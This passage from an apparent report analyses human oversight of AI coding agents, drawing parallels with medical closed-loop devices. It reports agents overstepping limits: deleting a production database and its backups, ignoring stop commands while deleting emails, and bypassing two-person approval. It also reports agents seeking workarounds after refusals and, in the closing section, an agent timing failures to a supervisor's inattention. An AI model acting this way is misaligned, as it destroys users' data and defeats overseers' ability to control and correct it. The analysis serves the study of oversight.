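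Seeing the agent fail may improve vigilance only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the difference is real, staged failures may be of limited use for training supervisors, because the benefit may disappear after even a short run of successes.

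Feedback looks more promising. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks, then saw how their solutions had performed and fixed 51% in the next three. Practice may explain some of the gain. The overall fix rate of 39% is hard to apply elsewhere. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which gave people more reason for suspicion than a reliable agent would. But nothing important depended on the code, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason.

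A better display did not solve the problem either. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used the browser agent to order a pizza. The agent's log listed three added items, but the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. The leaking insulin pods posed the same problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not clearly improve their accuracy, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. A test this small could have missed a useful gain in accuracy, but the results suggest that displays should not be judged by how quickly people work or how sure they feel.

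Experienced programmers take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that some treated passing tests as proof that the agent's code was correct. Anyone who did this would have missed the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

### Alarms and approval prompts

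For many agents, the nearest thing to an alarm is a prompt asking the user to approve an action. Alarm fatigue requires many alarms that need no action, and approval prompts easily meet this condition. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of those approvals are probably right, so the 97% does not show that people have stopped reading. To test whether they had, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

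This is stronger evidence of fatigue than most of the hospital studies provide, because every tester faced a real test of attention. But the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic also sells the automatic check it was comparing with human review, and it published the results when it made that check the default.

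People pay more attention to some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. A rejection may mean only that the user wanted something different, but it suggests that people read the plans. Similarly, the nurses in the larger Philadelphia study came quickly for the few alarms that needed them. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did some of their supervision before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and agreeing a plan with it, much as an anaesthetist chooses suitable patients and targets beforehand.

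Prompts can also be harder to check than most clinical alarms. A nurse who hears a low-oxygen alarm can look at the patient, but a programmer who sees a command may have no easy way to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving damage to files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 31 of these, users had approved a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do, such as a routine-looking command to run a script with other instructions inside it. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts in a session.

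Designers of agents can also rely less on human attention. In the experiment, Anthropic's automatic check, another AI system that examines each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It works more like automatic insulin suspension than like an alarm, because it can stop an action when nobody is watching. Anthropic made the check the default for Claude Code on several paid plans in August, and announced in October that it would extend the check to most Claude apps. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, although its experiment suggests that they should not do so through a long series of prompts.

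### Overriding the agent

Overrides help when the supervisor has information the machine lacks and can tell an error from correct but unfamiliar work. People who use AI agents often have that kind of information because they know what they want and why.

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom and also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is everything the agent does between one instruction and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

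That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users supervise better. Someone who approves every action can refuse one before it happens, so has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, and people who had bad results may have given up before reaching 750 sessions. As in the anaesthesia trials, nobody counted how many interventions were right. Anthropic did group the interruptions by reason, and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

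Interruptions are also rare relative to the number of actions the AI takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction led to about 10 actions on average. If that average holds for experienced users, who interrupt 9% of turns, they step in about once every 110 actions.

The same analysis found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts in the subject still ended in a verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices. However, an AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and it counted a user's corrections of the agent as a sign of expertise, so the two measures are not fully independent.

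Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern with a more objective measure. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven people in one group and six in the other. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that supervisors need to know the work itself, and that practice with the machine doesn't replace that knowledge. Similarly, in closed-loop anaesthesia, knowing how to anaesthetise a patient probably matters more than knowing how to operate the software.

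If so, skill degradation could be a bigger problem for AI agents than for closed-loop drug delivery, because people may lose the knowledge they use to check the work. One regular AI user described their coding skills to Dissanayake and colleagues as getting "rusty". This is only one person's impression, and the drop in detection among Polish endoscopists remains the better-known evidence.

A supervisor who knows less than the agent can still contribute. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents. In 8% to 18% of all corrections, the person caught an error in someone else's work. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether results made physical sense. The person also made mistakes, once stating that the team had collected no data when the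 files were already on the disk. These percentages cover only errors that someone caught, so they do not show how many went unnoticed.

An agent may also respond to an override differently from a pump. An insulin pump in manual mode does not look for another way to give the dose, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents look for other ways to finish a task after a user refuses permission. A workaround is useful if the user objected only to the agent opening a particular file, but not if they objected to what it was trying to achieve. A refusal therefore works better if the user can give a reason.

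### Handover

A handover to manual control needs enough time and a safe state to return to. An anaesthetist whose BIS electrodes come off usually has minutes before the patient wakes, but an agent's user may have no time to take over. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and all its backups on the same system in about nine seconds.

A study of 695 publicly reported incidents classed 60 as ones where people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it. The agent was taking the lead in 54 of those 60, compared with 242 of all 695. Like the FDA's database, these reports show how handovers fail but not how often.

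Some stop controls also failed. One user watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it kept deleting. By the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had deleted more than 200 emails. A rate limit like the one for propofol would have helped here too. If the email system had allowed only 10 deletions a minute, the agent would have needed 20 minutes to delete 200 emails.

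When an agent damages a file, a programmer can restore an earlier version, a fallback that clinicians do not have with patients. This works only if the agent cannot delete the backup, and it does not undo actions such as sending an email or making a payment.

Anthropic's study of autonomy estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, based on an AI model's reading of almost a million of them. That is still about 8,000 actions. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would take at least one irreversible step 55% of the time:

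1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long tasks would contain none and some would contain several. Designers could therefore let an agent edit files freely but make it wait before it sends or deletes anything.

Taking over also becomes harder as tasks get longer and more complex. In Anthropic's study, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, but only 67% on the most complex. Someone who returns to a long, complex task has to work out what the agent has already done, much as an anaesthetist needs to know how much propofol the pump has given. If the agent is more skilled than its supervisor, there may be nobody who can finish the job by hand. This may only delay a business report, but a patient in the middle of surgery still needs an anaesthetic.

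### Accountability

With agents, it is harder to ensure that the person held responsible has the time, information and authority to act. Wang and colleagues note that one person may set the task, another suffer the harm and a third have to repair it. They also argue that whoever decided what the agent could do without asking is partly responsible.

An agent can also inherit authority that an organisation meant for a person. In one case, Amazon's Kiro agent was using an engineer's elevated access to fix a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Article 14 of the EU AI Act would require high-risk systems to allow effective oversight, but access rules like Amazon's also depend on the organisation that uses the agent.

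The best experimental evidence on responsibility comes from teams of AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 cost $500 each:

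(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine that used the same model, one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points or less for the two least capable. But in a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves safely alone will do so in a team, or that a team that is safe on one task will be safe on another.

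In the sepsis task, the teams less often tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, or tried to fix the problem when they did notice. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each member of a group tends to leave a problem to the others. It explained the recommender results less well.

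Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work and telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, and give the whole team written safety requirements. The lead made testing and repair more likely, and the written requirements seemed to make the agents more cautious.

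These results come from one company's models in tasks designed so that safety and cost conflict. They do not show that naming a human supervisor would work the same way. But they support the principle behind the FDA's demand for a Sedasys supervisor with no other task, since giving responsibility to one agent with the power to act was more effective than sharing it among everyone.

### When does a supervisor reduce harm?

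A supervisor prevents some harm by catching the machine's failures and causes some by overriding it when it is right. Suppose a machine makes a decision that will cause harm with probability *f*, and the supervisor catches a share *d* of those failures. The supervisor also wrongly overrides a share *w* of the correct decisions, and a share *h* of those overrides cause harm:

harm without a supervisor = *f*

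harm with a supervisor = *f* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*) × *w* × *h*

This example uses invented values of 60% for *d*, 1 in 500 for *w* and 1 in 10 for *h*. If the machine fails once in 1,000 decisions, the supervisor misses failures in 0.04% of decisions and causes harm in about another 0.02%, so total harm falls from 0.10% to 0.06%. If the machine fails once in 10,000 decisions, the same supervisor misses 0.004% but still adds 0.02%, so total harm rises from 0.01% to 0.024%. The supervisor does more harm than good when the machine's failure rate is below about 1 in 3,000.

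| Failure rate | Share of failures caught | Harm without supervisor | Harm with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 0.01% | 0.024% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13.6%, as in the prompt experiment | 0.10% | 0.106% |
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The calculation assumes that every missed failure causes harm, that catching a failure prevents all of its harm, and that supervision costs nothing. It also assumes that the supervisor catches a fixed share of failures, but people probably catch a smaller share as failures become rarer. That would make a supervisor of a very reliable machine even less useful than the table suggests.

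Another assumption is that all harms are equally severe. If a machine failure does 10 times as much damage as a mistaken override, the supervisor is useful again at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, because supervision reduces severity-weighted harm from 0.10% to 0.06%. This is a good reason to keep a person watching an agent that controls large payments, even if the agent is seldom wrong.

Mistaken overrides also do less damage when waiting is safe. Refusing a harmless command usually delays a programmer by a few minutes, whereas stopping insulin or propofol without good reason can hurt the patient. If only 1 in 1,000 mistaken refusals caused harm, a supervisor who caught 60% of failures would reduce harm from 0.01% to about 0.004% at the lower failure rate. Even if all of the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users reject were harmless, mistaken refusals would raise the total to only about 0.007%.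 In software, missed failures are therefore a greater danger than excessive interference.

Failures can also be correlated, meaning that one makes another more likely. If 20 copies of an agent make the same mistake and a supervisor has an independent 60% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing all 20 is about 1 in 90 million. If the supervisor instead has a 60% chance of recognising that kind of mistake, and so catches either all 20 or none, the chance of missing them all is 40%. The average harm is the same in both cases, but in the second it comes all at once. However, someone who recognises the mistake once can stop every copy, much as a recall removes a whole batch of faulty pumps.

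A supervisor may also tend to miss the same errors as an automatic safeguard. In Anthropic's prompt experiment, the testers refused 137 of the 937 dangerous commands that the automatic check blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). If the testers' refusals had been independent of the check's results, they would have refused about 16 of those 116. Adding human approval to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

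Deliberate failures would change the calculation more. Suppose a supervisor is alert two-thirds of the time, catching 90% of failures when alert and none otherwise, for an average of 60%. That average is a reasonable guide for a drug loop, because a BIS monitor is no more likely to fail when the anaesthetist looks away. But an agent that could predict the supervisor's attention and was trying to avoid detection could time its failures for the third of the time when the supervisor is not alert. The supervisor would then catch none of them, and total harm would be 0.12%, slightly more than with no supervisor.

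Such an agent would not need to start out intending to deceive. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on users' approval, tired users who approve confident summaries will teach the agents to produce more of them. They suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check whether its supervisor still catches them. This would estimate *d* much better than asking supervisors how careful they are, but only for the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

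Supervision could also reduce *f* itself, which the formula leaves out, by deterring an agent that expects someone to catch it. It cannot deter a device fault such as a blocked tube. Deterrence would work best if the agent could not predict when a person would check, so a few thorough checks at random times might achieve more than a prompt for every action.
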